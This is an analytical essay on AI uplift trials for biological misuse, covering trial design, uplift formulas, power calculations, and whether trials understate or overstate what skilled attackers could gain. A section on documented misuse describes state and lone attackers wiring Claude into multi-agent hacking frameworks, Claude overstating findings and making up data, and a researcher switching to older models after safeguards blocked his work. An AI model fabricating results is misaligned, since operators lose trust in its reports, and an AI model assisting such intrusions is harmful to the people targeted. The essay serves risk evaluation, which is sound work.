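# What participants gain from AI in uplift trials, and what a skilled malicious user could gain

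## What an uplift trial measures and whom its participants stand for

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have access to an AI model with similar people who do not, on tasks that resemble steps toward misuse. Many of the tasks come from biology because people worry that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. The design comes from medicine, where researchers assign patients at random to a new drug or to a comparison treatment. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such experiments on AI. Seven of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews dealt in some way with worst-case misuse by an attacker. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit students, office staff or professionals. Anyone who uses the results has to judge how far they apply to someone who means harm and has prepared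 for it.

### A small trial at Los Alamos

In one of the smallest trials, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. The researchers randomly split them into two groups, or arms, of five. The AI arm had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. The internet-only arm could search the web but could not use AI.

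All ten received the same assignment, a common exercise in which bacteria take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a protein from it. They had the same equipment, about three days, and a second attempt if the first failed. Success was measured objectively, by whether the bacteria grew and whether an instrument then detected the protein in the sample.

Because participants are assigned at random, talent, patience and manual dexterity differ between the arms only by chance. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

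Four of the five people with AI finished the task, compared with three of the five without it. Such a result is usually expressed as a difference or a ratio. The difference is 80% minus 60%, or 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. (In medicine, "risk" usually means the chance of falling ill, but here it means the chance of completing the task.) A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that the people with AI did worse.

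With five people in each group, each person accounts for 20 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore claim only that their results are consistent with uplift. They add that staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices can do unaided. The pilot still shows how much the result depends on what counts as success. On the first attempt, three people with AI finished and one without AI did, a risk ratio of 3. On the second attempt, two more people finished in the internet-only arm and one more in the AI arm, which halved the difference from two people to one. If success means that the instrument confirmed the protein, three people succeeded with AI and two without, a ratio of 1.5. The second attempts also show that persistence can raise the success rate in both arms, which matters for any argument about attackers who keep trying.

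Trial designers also choose what the comparison arm can use. Developers sometimes try to approximate the 2023 web, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, because search engines and web pages now contain a good deal of AI output. In a far larger laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked email and messaging as well as AI, so recruits could not ask a knowledgeable friend, though a real attacker might have one.

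### Why developers and governments run them

Developers can no longer argue that their models have little to offer an attacker on the grounds that the models do worse than experts on biology questions. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score did not show whether an untrained person could do anything in a laboratory with such help.

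The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes uplift studies as a way to assess a model's counterfactual impact, meaning what people can do with it that they could not do with existing tools such as web search. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies with the most advanced models to test whether those models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons (his successor revoked the order in January 2025). *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which reports a trial by the research institute RAND, cites that order and the lack of settled methods for assessing such threats as reasons for the work.

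### Realized and available uplift

Trials report what their own participants gained. Call this realized uplift:

$$U_{\text{realized}} = p_1 - p_0$$

where $p_1$ is the participants' success rate with AI and $p_0$ is their success rate without it. For a decision about misuse the more relevant quantity is available uplift, the same difference for a specified attacker $a$:

$$U_{\text{available}}(a) = q_1(a) - q_0(a)$$

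Here $q_1(a)$ is the attacker's chance of success when using AI as well as that attacker can, and $q_0(a)$ is the chance without AI, using whatever training, colleagues, money and time the attacker has. Both must refer to a particular attacker because, as Romero-Severson and colleagues point out, uplift becomes a clear concept only once somebody has described the actor, the motive and the resources. Uplift may mean finishing a task at all for one actor and making more of the product for another.

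Both terms can differ between recruits and attacker. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$U_{\text{available}}(a) - U_{\text{realized}} = \big[q_1(a) - p_1\big] - \big[q_0(a) - p_0\big]$$

The first bracket is the attacker's lead over the recruits when everyone has AI, and the second is that lead when nobody has it. Available uplift exceeds realized uplift only if AI widens the lead. A capable attacker could do better with AI than a group of undergraduates without gaining more from it, because the attacker's lead may be just as large without AI.

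Some invented numbers make the point.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial recruits | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| Attacker with no laboratory training who is very good with AI | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 |
| Attacker who is a trained biologist | 60% | 63% | 3 points | 1.05 |

A trial with these recruits would badly understate what the untrained attacker gains and slightly overstate what the biologist gains. The biologist has the smallest uplift in the table but is the most likely to succeed. The uplift is small partly because a high baseline limits it. Someone who already succeeds 60% of the time can gain at most 40 percentage points, and the risk ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. A small uplift means that the AI model accounts for little of the danger on that task, though the attacker may still be dangerous.

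A similar pattern appears in experiments outside biology. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, gave 667 people reasoning problems to solve with and without AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points. Lower-ability participants gained the most, though high-ability participants performed best overall. Reasoning problems differ greatly from laboratory work, so the size of the gains does not transfer to it, but the study shows that the people who gain most need not be those who perform best.

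An uplift ratio is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 from a trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Taken alone, a ratio of 2.53 could mean a rise from 2% to 5% or from 30% to 76%.

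*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organizations define "uplift" in contradictory ways: one RAND paper uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word also suggests a gain, although either formula above can give a negative result.

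### AI skill and domain skill

An attacker can be skilled in two ways. Domain skill is knowledge and practical ability in a subject such as laboratory biology, and AI skill is the ability to get good work out of AI models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes the two, asking researchers to specify both whether a trial's participants are novices or experts and whether they are used to AI.

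Riedl and Weidmann found some evidence for this separation. They could statistically distinguish how well a person solves problems alone from how well the same person solves them with AI. People who were good at inferring what others know did better with AI, but no better alone. They measured general reasoning rather than a skill learned over years, so their result supports the distinction in the table below but doesn't prove it for biology.

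| | Low domain skill | High domain skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Low AI skill** | A student with no laboratory training who asks a chatbot short questions. Most trial recruits belong here or close by. | A virologist with twenty years at the bench who rarely uses AI |
| **High AI skill** | A software engineer who builds AI tools and has never worked in a laboratory | A biologist who uses AI models every day to plan and check experiments |

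Recruits can be placed more confidently on domain skill than on AI skill. The Los Alamos volunteers had no laboratory experience, and Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of laboratory experience in the relevant techniques. AI skill varies more among recruits and changes over time. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Recruits can therefore move down the left-hand column, and realized uplift can grow, even if the model stays the same.

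Trials can also recruit participants to fill the other squares. In the RAND trial, which used models from the summer of 2023, teams of three acted as attackers and wrote plans that experts then scored. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each regular team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with AI experience. They added two teams with little biology or AI experience and one that knew AI very well but lacked biology experience. Three extra teams are too few to compare. Still, an attacker may be a group, like the regular teams, and a group can combine skills that no single member has.

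"Skilled malicious user" can thus mean the engineer, the virologist or the biologist who works with AI daily, who occupy three of the four squares. The gap between the recruits' gain and the attacker's gain differs for each. The engineer starts from roughly the recruits' baseline, so nearly all of the gap comes from better use of AI, and a novice trial is likely to understate the engineer's gain. The virologist starts from a much higher baseline and may gain less than the recruits do. For the biologist with both skills, the two brackets in the formula have opposite effects, and nobody can say in advance which is larger.

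How many people in each square would want to do harm is a separate question. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people have both the motive and the expertise. That is a reason to care about the squares on the left, where a motivated person is more likely to be, but it does not mean the squares on the right contain no motivated people.

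### What the model can do and what people get out of it

Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In an uplift trial the participants do the eliciting, so the result reflects their skill with AI as well as the model's ability. Righetti makes the same point about the trial he helped run.

Maximal elicitation is an attempt by skilled staff to get a model's best possible performance on a task. It comes closer to what an expert user could get from the model, though the staff may still miss a method that someone finds later.

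A model-alone score is the model's score on a task when it works without a participant. A person using the model can score lower or higher than that. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people with AI did better than unaided people but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets Riedl and Weidmann's data as showing that people with AI also improved on problems that neither could solve separately.

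Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. The need for it limits how much written advice can help a beginner. While preparing the Los Alamos trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

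### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what a trial's result implies for an attacker. Some think trials understate the danger, because ordinary recruits leave unused much of the model's ability that a determined attacker would use. Others argue that the figures from maximal elicitation overstate it, since an attacker needs materials, hands-on work and tacit knowledge as well as good answers. A third group thinks novices are too narrow a choice of participant and wants trials of trained scientists as well.

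Much of this depends on facts that experiments could establish, at least in part. Experiments could measure how far novices with AI fall short of the model alone on written tasks, and how much a better written answer improves what a person can do by hand. They could also test whether novices fail at lab work because they asked poor questions or because the models gave them wrong answers, and whether a trained biologist gets anything from AI that colleagues and the published literature do not already provide.

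## The case that trials understate what a skilled attacker could gain

Some people who run uplift trials warn against treating the results as an estimate of what a capable attacker could gain. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, writes that trials like it measure "the combined effect of a model's maximum capability and participants' ability to use it". Someone who uses the same model better than the participants did could get more out of it, and the trial does not measure how much more.

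In that trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working with harmless stand-ins on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. On the three central tasks taken together, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either arm that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it (the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is 0.24 to 2.62).

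Hong and colleagues say that their results "may not be appropriate for use as an estimate of 'worst-case frontier risk'". They expect novices to become better at getting help from models, and they did not test models with further tools built on top of them. They also say the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

Researchers restrict what trial participants can do for good reasons, such as a fair comparison, a fixed end date and a safe laboratory, but an attacker doesn't face these restrictions. An attacker can work longer hours, bring in partners, build tools, pick a different model or wait for better methods. A government worried about a catastrophe also needs to know what the most capable person likely to attempt one could do, while researchers usually report the average result for their participants.

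The formula for the gap between available and realized uplift implies that a restriction makes a trial understate available uplift only if lifting it would help people with AI more than people without AI. Limited AI skill, missing tools, unadapted models and undiscovered techniques meet this condition because they cannot hold back people who have no AI. Short hours, weak motivation and working alone hold back both groups, so their effect is harder to predict.

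### Limits that affect only the people with AI

A novice may not know what to ask, may give up on a question that the model could have answered if it were reworded, or may follow a wrong answer without noticing. These failures lower the success rate in the AI arm but not in the internet-only arm. Small failures also compound when a task has many steps. Consider a hypothetical five-step task in which each step works only if the user gets a correct answer, and the user cannot retry. A user who gets correct answers 90% of the time completes the task 59% of the time (0.9⁵), while a user who gets them 60% of the time completes it 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The example assumes that a correct answer is enough to make a step work, which is doubtful in a laboratory.

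Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to an arm. The training covered general good practice and used no examples from the study's tasks. Righetti thinks many participants may still have been slow to learn. He notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. He says it will take more data to know whether images help.

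The best evidence that novices leave some of a model's ability unused comes from written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and also scored the models alone. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some even had experience writing prompts or evaluating models. On tasks where the answer is the end product, a user with more AI skill could presumably have recovered at least part of what these novices missed.

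Purpose-built software, called scaffolding, can make up for skill that a user lacks. It lets a model run programs, search databases, keep notes from one day to the next or divide a job among several copies of itself. For instance, a program that checks every DNA sequence the model proposes would catch mistakes that a beginner cannot see. Hong and colleagues say that their results do not estimate the effect of AI with such additions. An attacker could also use a model further trained on the subject, whereas the trial's participants could use only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

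Trials also understate what an attacker could gain because participants can't use techniques discovered after the trial ends. Users and outside companies keep finding better ways to work with a model after its release, and Righetti expects that it could take months for third parties to build tools that make a given model more useful. The last laboratory session took place on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared about six months later. By then, anyone trying to misuse one of the tested models could use methods developed in those six months, which no participant had.

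Trial results can also go out of date as new models are released. By Righetti's count, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, and participants received Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. A result can be accurate for the models tested but of little use for judging newer ones. This is a separate problem from understating what the tested models could do for an attacker.

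### Limits that hold back both groups

The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours at most. Between sessions they could not use their assigned AI models and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker would do both. But the internet-only arm had the same limits on hours and home study, and its participants would also have used extra time to catch up.

A simple calculation shows why more time can increase or decrease uplift. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 20% of the time with AI and 10% without it, regardless of earlier failures. If $s$ is the chance of success per attempt, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$.

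| Attempts | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 26 points | 1.6 |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 11 points | 1.1 |

The difference grows while most people are still failing and shrinks once most people have succeeded. The risk ratio falls all the way down.

Results from the wet-lab trial fit both ends of this table. Hardly anyone had finished all three central tasks, so more time might have widened the difference, if AI raises the chance of success at all. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps and found that a larger share of the AI arm had completed the step in 21 cases, which suggests that some people with AI were closer to finishing when the trial stopped. By contrast, many people in both arms succeeded at growing human cells in a dish, 68.8% with AI and 55.3% with only the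 internet, and the people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. A longer trial could have let the internet-only arm catch up on that task, as happened at Los Alamos when the volunteers made their second attempts.

It is also hard to say whether participants' motivation makes trials overstate or understate what an attacker could gain. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The researchers saw this as an advantage because it gave participants little reason to cheat by using AI when they weren't allowed to. But it also gave participants less reason to question a plausible answer, compare it with a second model's or start again. An attacker who cares about the outcome would probably check more.

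Stronger motivation would increase the trial's uplift only if extra effort helps people with AI more than people without it. That would be the case if using AI well takes more patience than using a search engine well. But stronger motivation could just as plausibly reduce the uplift, because a chatbot does some of the reading for people who don't feel like doing it, and a motivated person without AI would have read the papers anyway. Participants in the wet-lab trial attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so poor attendance was not the problem.

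Having participants work alone may be the most artificial restriction. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting help, and is still limited by their own expertise and the physical work. An organized group can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into practical capacity.

But a team is also stronger without AI. According to the review, states and groups with similar resources may get less relative uplift because they start from a high baseline, though even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a group already has specialist staff and advanced laboratories. The review therefore advises evaluators to report uplift separately for different kinds of user, and warns against extrapolating from one population to all of them.

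### How an average can hide a few very effective users

Even if some recruits used AI as well as a skilled attacker would, the headline result might not reveal it. Imagine a task that 6% of people complete without AI. With AI, 95% of users still complete it 6% of the time, because they get nothing useful from the model. The remaining 5% know how to work with AI, and 40% of them complete it. The success rate of the whole AI arm is

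$$0.95 \times 0.06 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.057 + 0.020 = 0.077$$

or 7.7%. The average uplift is 1.7 percentage points and the risk ratio is about 1.3. For the effective users, the uplift is 34 points and the risk ratio is about 6.7.

With 77 people in each arm, about as many as in the wet-lab trial, the expected number of successes is 77 × 0.077, or about 5.9, with AI and 77 × 0.06, or about 4.6, without it. The AI arm would contain about four effective users, who would produce one or two successes in total. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two arms of this size by about three successes, so a difference of 1.3 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

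To find out how large a trial would have to be, researchers use a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people per arm, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are again the success rates with and without AI. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a difference that really exists. With the numbers from the example,

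$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0711 + 0.0564)}{0.017^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1275}{0.000289} \approx 3{,}460$$

The trial would need roughly 3,500 people per arm, or 7,000 in all. Righetti reports that the wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million with 153 participants. Most of that cost was fixed, but nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial with several thousand participants.

A trial that recruited only effective users would need far fewer people. For a comparison of 40% with 6%, the same formula gives about 20 people per arm, though it is only a rough guide for groups that small. But it is hard to identify effective users beforehand. Hong and colleagues looked for subgroups that benefited more from AI in the cell task and found none, but such an analysis could easily miss four unusual people.

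The example also shows how to read an upper limit on uplift. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.6. That bound applies to the average effect, so it is consistent with a ratio of 6.7 for one user in twenty.

How much the minority of effective users matters depends on how common they are among attackers. If attackers resemble the recruits, with one effective user in twenty, the average success rate of 7.7% is right for them too. If half of all attackers were effective users, perhaps because people who plan something difficult first learn to use their tools, the average success rate among attackers would be 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 40%, or 23%. The 5% and the 40% are invented, so the calculation is not evidence that such users exist, only that a trial of the usual size could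 not rule them out.

### What documented attackers have done with AI

Records of actual misuse can at least show whether attackers work with AI the way trial participants do. The fullest public account of a single operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it considers to be sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Claude Code is a product that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

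Anthropic estimates from the speed and number of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one sequence the company describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The group had built its own framework for this, which connected copies of Claude to ordinary security-testing programs, most of them open source, gave each copy part of the job and tracked progress over several days. The hacking tools contained little that was new. The group had put its development work into making the model and the tools operate together, and participants in the wet-lab trial had no addition of this kind.

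Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. People who know the field can do this checking, but a novice might not have known it was needed.

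The figure of 80 to 90 percent measures a share of the labour, not uplift. A state-sponsored group might have carried out the same intrusions by hand, with more staff and more time. To calculate available uplift, we would need to know how many intrusions the group would have managed without Claude, and there was no comparison group to show that.

Attackers with fewer resources have also used AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, states that GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone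 can now download a public framework that reproduces much of the group's scaffolding. These changes took less than a year, which supports Righetti's point about tools that arrive months after a model has been tested.

A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used AI agents against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least four websites using a technique developed with Claude's help, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. In another operation, Chinese-speaking operators in Hunan province ran several lines of work in parallel and kept records so that each session could resume where the last had stopped. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month.

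Anthropic's cases support a weaker claim than its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Two of the operators in Hunan were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had interned at a security company. The activist built a custom scanner and a system for managing several agents. These people had a good deal of AI skill and at least some domain skill, and nobody can tell from the reports how much each kind of skill contributed.

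The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. One copy of the model wrote code, a second did research and a third reviewed the code. The group carried out a test firing, which appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

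### What these cases can and cannot show about biology

The cases show that some attackers work without the restrictions of an uplift trial. They had teams, or used several copies of a model to do a team's work. They built tools, continued for weeks and tried again after failures. A trial participant who types questions into a chatbot for four hours a day represents any of these attackers poorly.

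A biological attacker who worked this way might not gain as much. A model can run a piece of code, see within seconds whether it works and try again, hundreds of times if necessary, whereas growing cells takes days and a person has to do it. Methods that depend on rapid automatic retries should therefore carry over better to the computational side of biology, such as designing a sequence or analysing data, than to work at the bench. The rocket is a closer comparison in this respect, because the software had to work in the physical world and apparently didn't at the first attempt. However, we can learn very little about rockets from one failed test, and even less about microbes.

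Anthropic also describes five biological cases, which it believes are the first any company has made public. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on avian influenza. Anthropic's safeguards blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a customer of an unauthorized reseller used the much newer Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour.

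These cases confirm that some scientists in biology, too, use AI persistently and for real projects. They do not show what the scientists could do with AI that they could not have done without it. Producing a grant application in an hour saves a specialist many days of writing, but the specialist still has to make the experiment work. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its access controls to use its models for work with both peaceful and harmful applications, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

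These reports cover only selected cases, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and describes only what it detected. It chose the cases because they were notable and says that they are not typical misuse. The reports may omit the most careful attackers because nobody caught them, and attackers whose attempts with AI failed because those failures were not worth describing. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, so they can't be used to estimate uplift in biology or computer crime.

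### Which mechanisms have evidence behind them

A restriction in a trial makes it understate the danger only if an attacker can escape that restriction and would gain more from AI by doing so. The documented cases concern the first condition. There is much less evidence for the second in biology.

| Restriction on participants | Have attackers worked without it? | Would lifting it raise uplift in biology? |
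|---|---|---|
| Limited AI skill | Yes, in computer attacks | Very likely on written tasks; unknown at the bench |
| Short hours, no work between sessions | Yes, for weeks or months | Could raise or lower it |
| Weak motivation | Almost certainly | Unknown; could raise or lower it |
| No team | Yes | Plausible, but a team is also stronger without AI |
| No purpose-built tools | Yes, with frameworks of their own | Plausible, especially for work on a computer |
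| No adapted model | Not in the cases above | Plausible |
| Only techniques known at the time | Yes; new methods spread within a year | Plausible; the size is unknown |

Limited AI skill is the only mechanism in the table with direct evidence from biology, and that evidence comes from written tasks, not lab work. In the wet-lab trial, Hong and colleagues found that heavier use of AI did not predict success in growing cells. Heavy use is not the same as skilled use, so this result does not refute the mechanism, but a link between use and success would have given it some support.

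Some differences between recruits and attackers could instead lead trials to overstate what an attacker would gain. Experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* pointed out that companies sometimes use their own employees as participants, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. Participants with a security clearance may know far more about the subject than many attackers. Trials can also make the work easier than it would be in real life. For example, the models in the wet-lab trial ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

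Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. He still reads the wet-lab result as a sign that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores. But he concludes that if trials do underestimate the effect, policymakers cannot rely on them alone.

Experiments could answer part of this question. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies train participants to use AI more thoroughly and more often. If well-trained novices finished laboratory tasks much more often than novices with four hours of training, a lack of AI skill would explain some of the missing uplift in laboratory work as well as in written tasks. If they did no better, the explanation would have to be the models, the difficulty of the manual work, or AI skills that a training course does not teach.

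## The case that elicited capability overstates what an attacker could do

A companion study to the wet-lab trial asked biologists and forecasters with strong track records how many novices would finish all three central tasks. They predicted 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI, as Hong and colleagues report. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. People who think the results of maximal elicitation exaggerate the danger can cite this error. By mid-2025 the models looked impressive on paper, but they didn't enable beginners to complete the laboratory work. On this view, a trial with real people is the better guide because it includes everything between a good answer and a finished product.

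The forecasters also expected nearly twice as many successes without AI as there were, so part of their error was about the difficulty of the tasks rather than the models. They predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which falls inside the trial's wide confidence interval (upper bound 2.62). However, the trial does rule out a success rate near 27% for novices with the models and training they had.

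### How the expert's knowledge enters the result

When a virologist gets a useful answer from a model, it is partly because the virologist knew what to ask and which details to include. Hong and colleagues add that experts can judge the answer critically.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about some laboratory problem correctly. A novice accepts every answer, so the novice ends up with the right one 70% of the time. A specialist recognizes nine wrong answers in ten and asks again, each time with a fresh 70% chance. The specialist ends up with the right answer with probability

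$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.7}{0.73} \approx 0.96$$

If a job needs five right answers, the specialist gets all five 81% of the time and the novice 17% of the time. Both used the same model. A company that reports the 96% has measured its model and its biologists together, and the figure does not apply to an attacker without a biologist's knowledge. (If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, asking again helps less and the gap is smaller.)

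Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that users without enough knowledge of the subject cannot evaluate a model's guidance. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes her point as the paradox of uplift, in which anyone who needs the model's help cannot tell when that help is bad. A reporter for Transformer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, had a mild version of this problem when she looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and understood little of the results.

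The paradox doesn't always hold. A beginner can discover some mistakes without expertise, because the cells die or the test comes back negative, and can then ask again. The paradox applies best where feedback comes late or doesn't show which step went wrong.

Experts miss errors too. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that people with PhD-level training worked faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments with its models than with the internet alone. Yet every plan contained a mistake serious enough to make the experiment fail. When experts proposed an unworkable idea, the models often developed it further instead of advising against it. So even experts' results can overstate how well their plans would work in a laboratory.

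### What written tests leave out

AI companies rely heavily on written tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological evaluations. Automatically graded question sets (benchmarks) made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

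Experts write many of these questions in technical language. In doing so, they do work that a beginner would otherwise have to do, such as noticing that something has gone wrong and picking out the observations that matter. A high score shows that the model can answer a well-put question, but not that a novice could have asked it. Novices using AI have scored well below the models alone on written tests.

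Some test questions have little to do with an attacker's problems. Ho and Berg give the example of ProtocolQA, in which a model must find errors deliberately inserted into published laboratory instructions. An attacker could look up the correct version. They have more confidence in the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions on which virologists with internet access averaged only 22% in their own specialties. Even so, they think a good score on such tests is much harder to interpret than a bad one. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not help an attacker.

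Written answers don't test what a person can do by hand. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which one institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to make. The plant received detailed instructions and samples but still needed five years. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three additional years of experiments. The plant was attempting industrial production, which is far more than a small group would need. But its staff were professionals with full instructions, so the case is evidence that even trained people need more than good written advice.

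Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the point. They write that virologists do not rank manual skill clearly above other obstacles, and that a troubleshooting test captures the part of practical know-how that people can put into words.

### A chain in which every step must succeed

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long pathway to an attack. Abi Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, turns this into arithmetic. If an attack consists of steps that must all succeed, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step:

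$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_7$$

If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them is $P = 0.5^7$, or about 0.8%. Raising one step's chance of success raises $P$ by the same factor, so even perfect help with one step can only double $P$, although the gains from help with every step multiply together.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all seven |
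|---|---|
| All seven at 50% | 0.8% |
| One at 90%, six at 50% | 1.4% |
| One at 100%, six at 50% | 1.6% |
| Three at 90%, four at 50% | 4.6% |
| All seven at 60% | 2.8% |
| All seven at 70% | 8.2% |
| All seven at 90% | 48% |

Olvera concludes that an unskilled attacker without very substantial resources has almost no chance of succeeding, because AI helps with research, planning and finding supplies, but the remaining steps are physical. On that assumption, the upper rows of the table are the relevant ones.

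Her critics could cite the lower rows. A rise from 50% to 70% is a factor of 1.4, the same as the trial's pooled estimate of AI's effect on a typical laboratory task. A factor of 1.4 at all seven steps makes the whole chain 10.5 times as likely to succeed. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the trial's estimate is also compatible with no effect, and nobody has tested most of the steps outside the laboratory. Still, small gains on single tasks in a trial could matter a good deal if AI helps at every step.

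The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts per step, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing a step is 87.5% and the chance of finishing is 39%. Independence is a generous assumption for a novice, who may repeat the same unnoticed mistake. Olvera points out that the attacker may not notice a mistake until several steps later, and then has to go back and start again.

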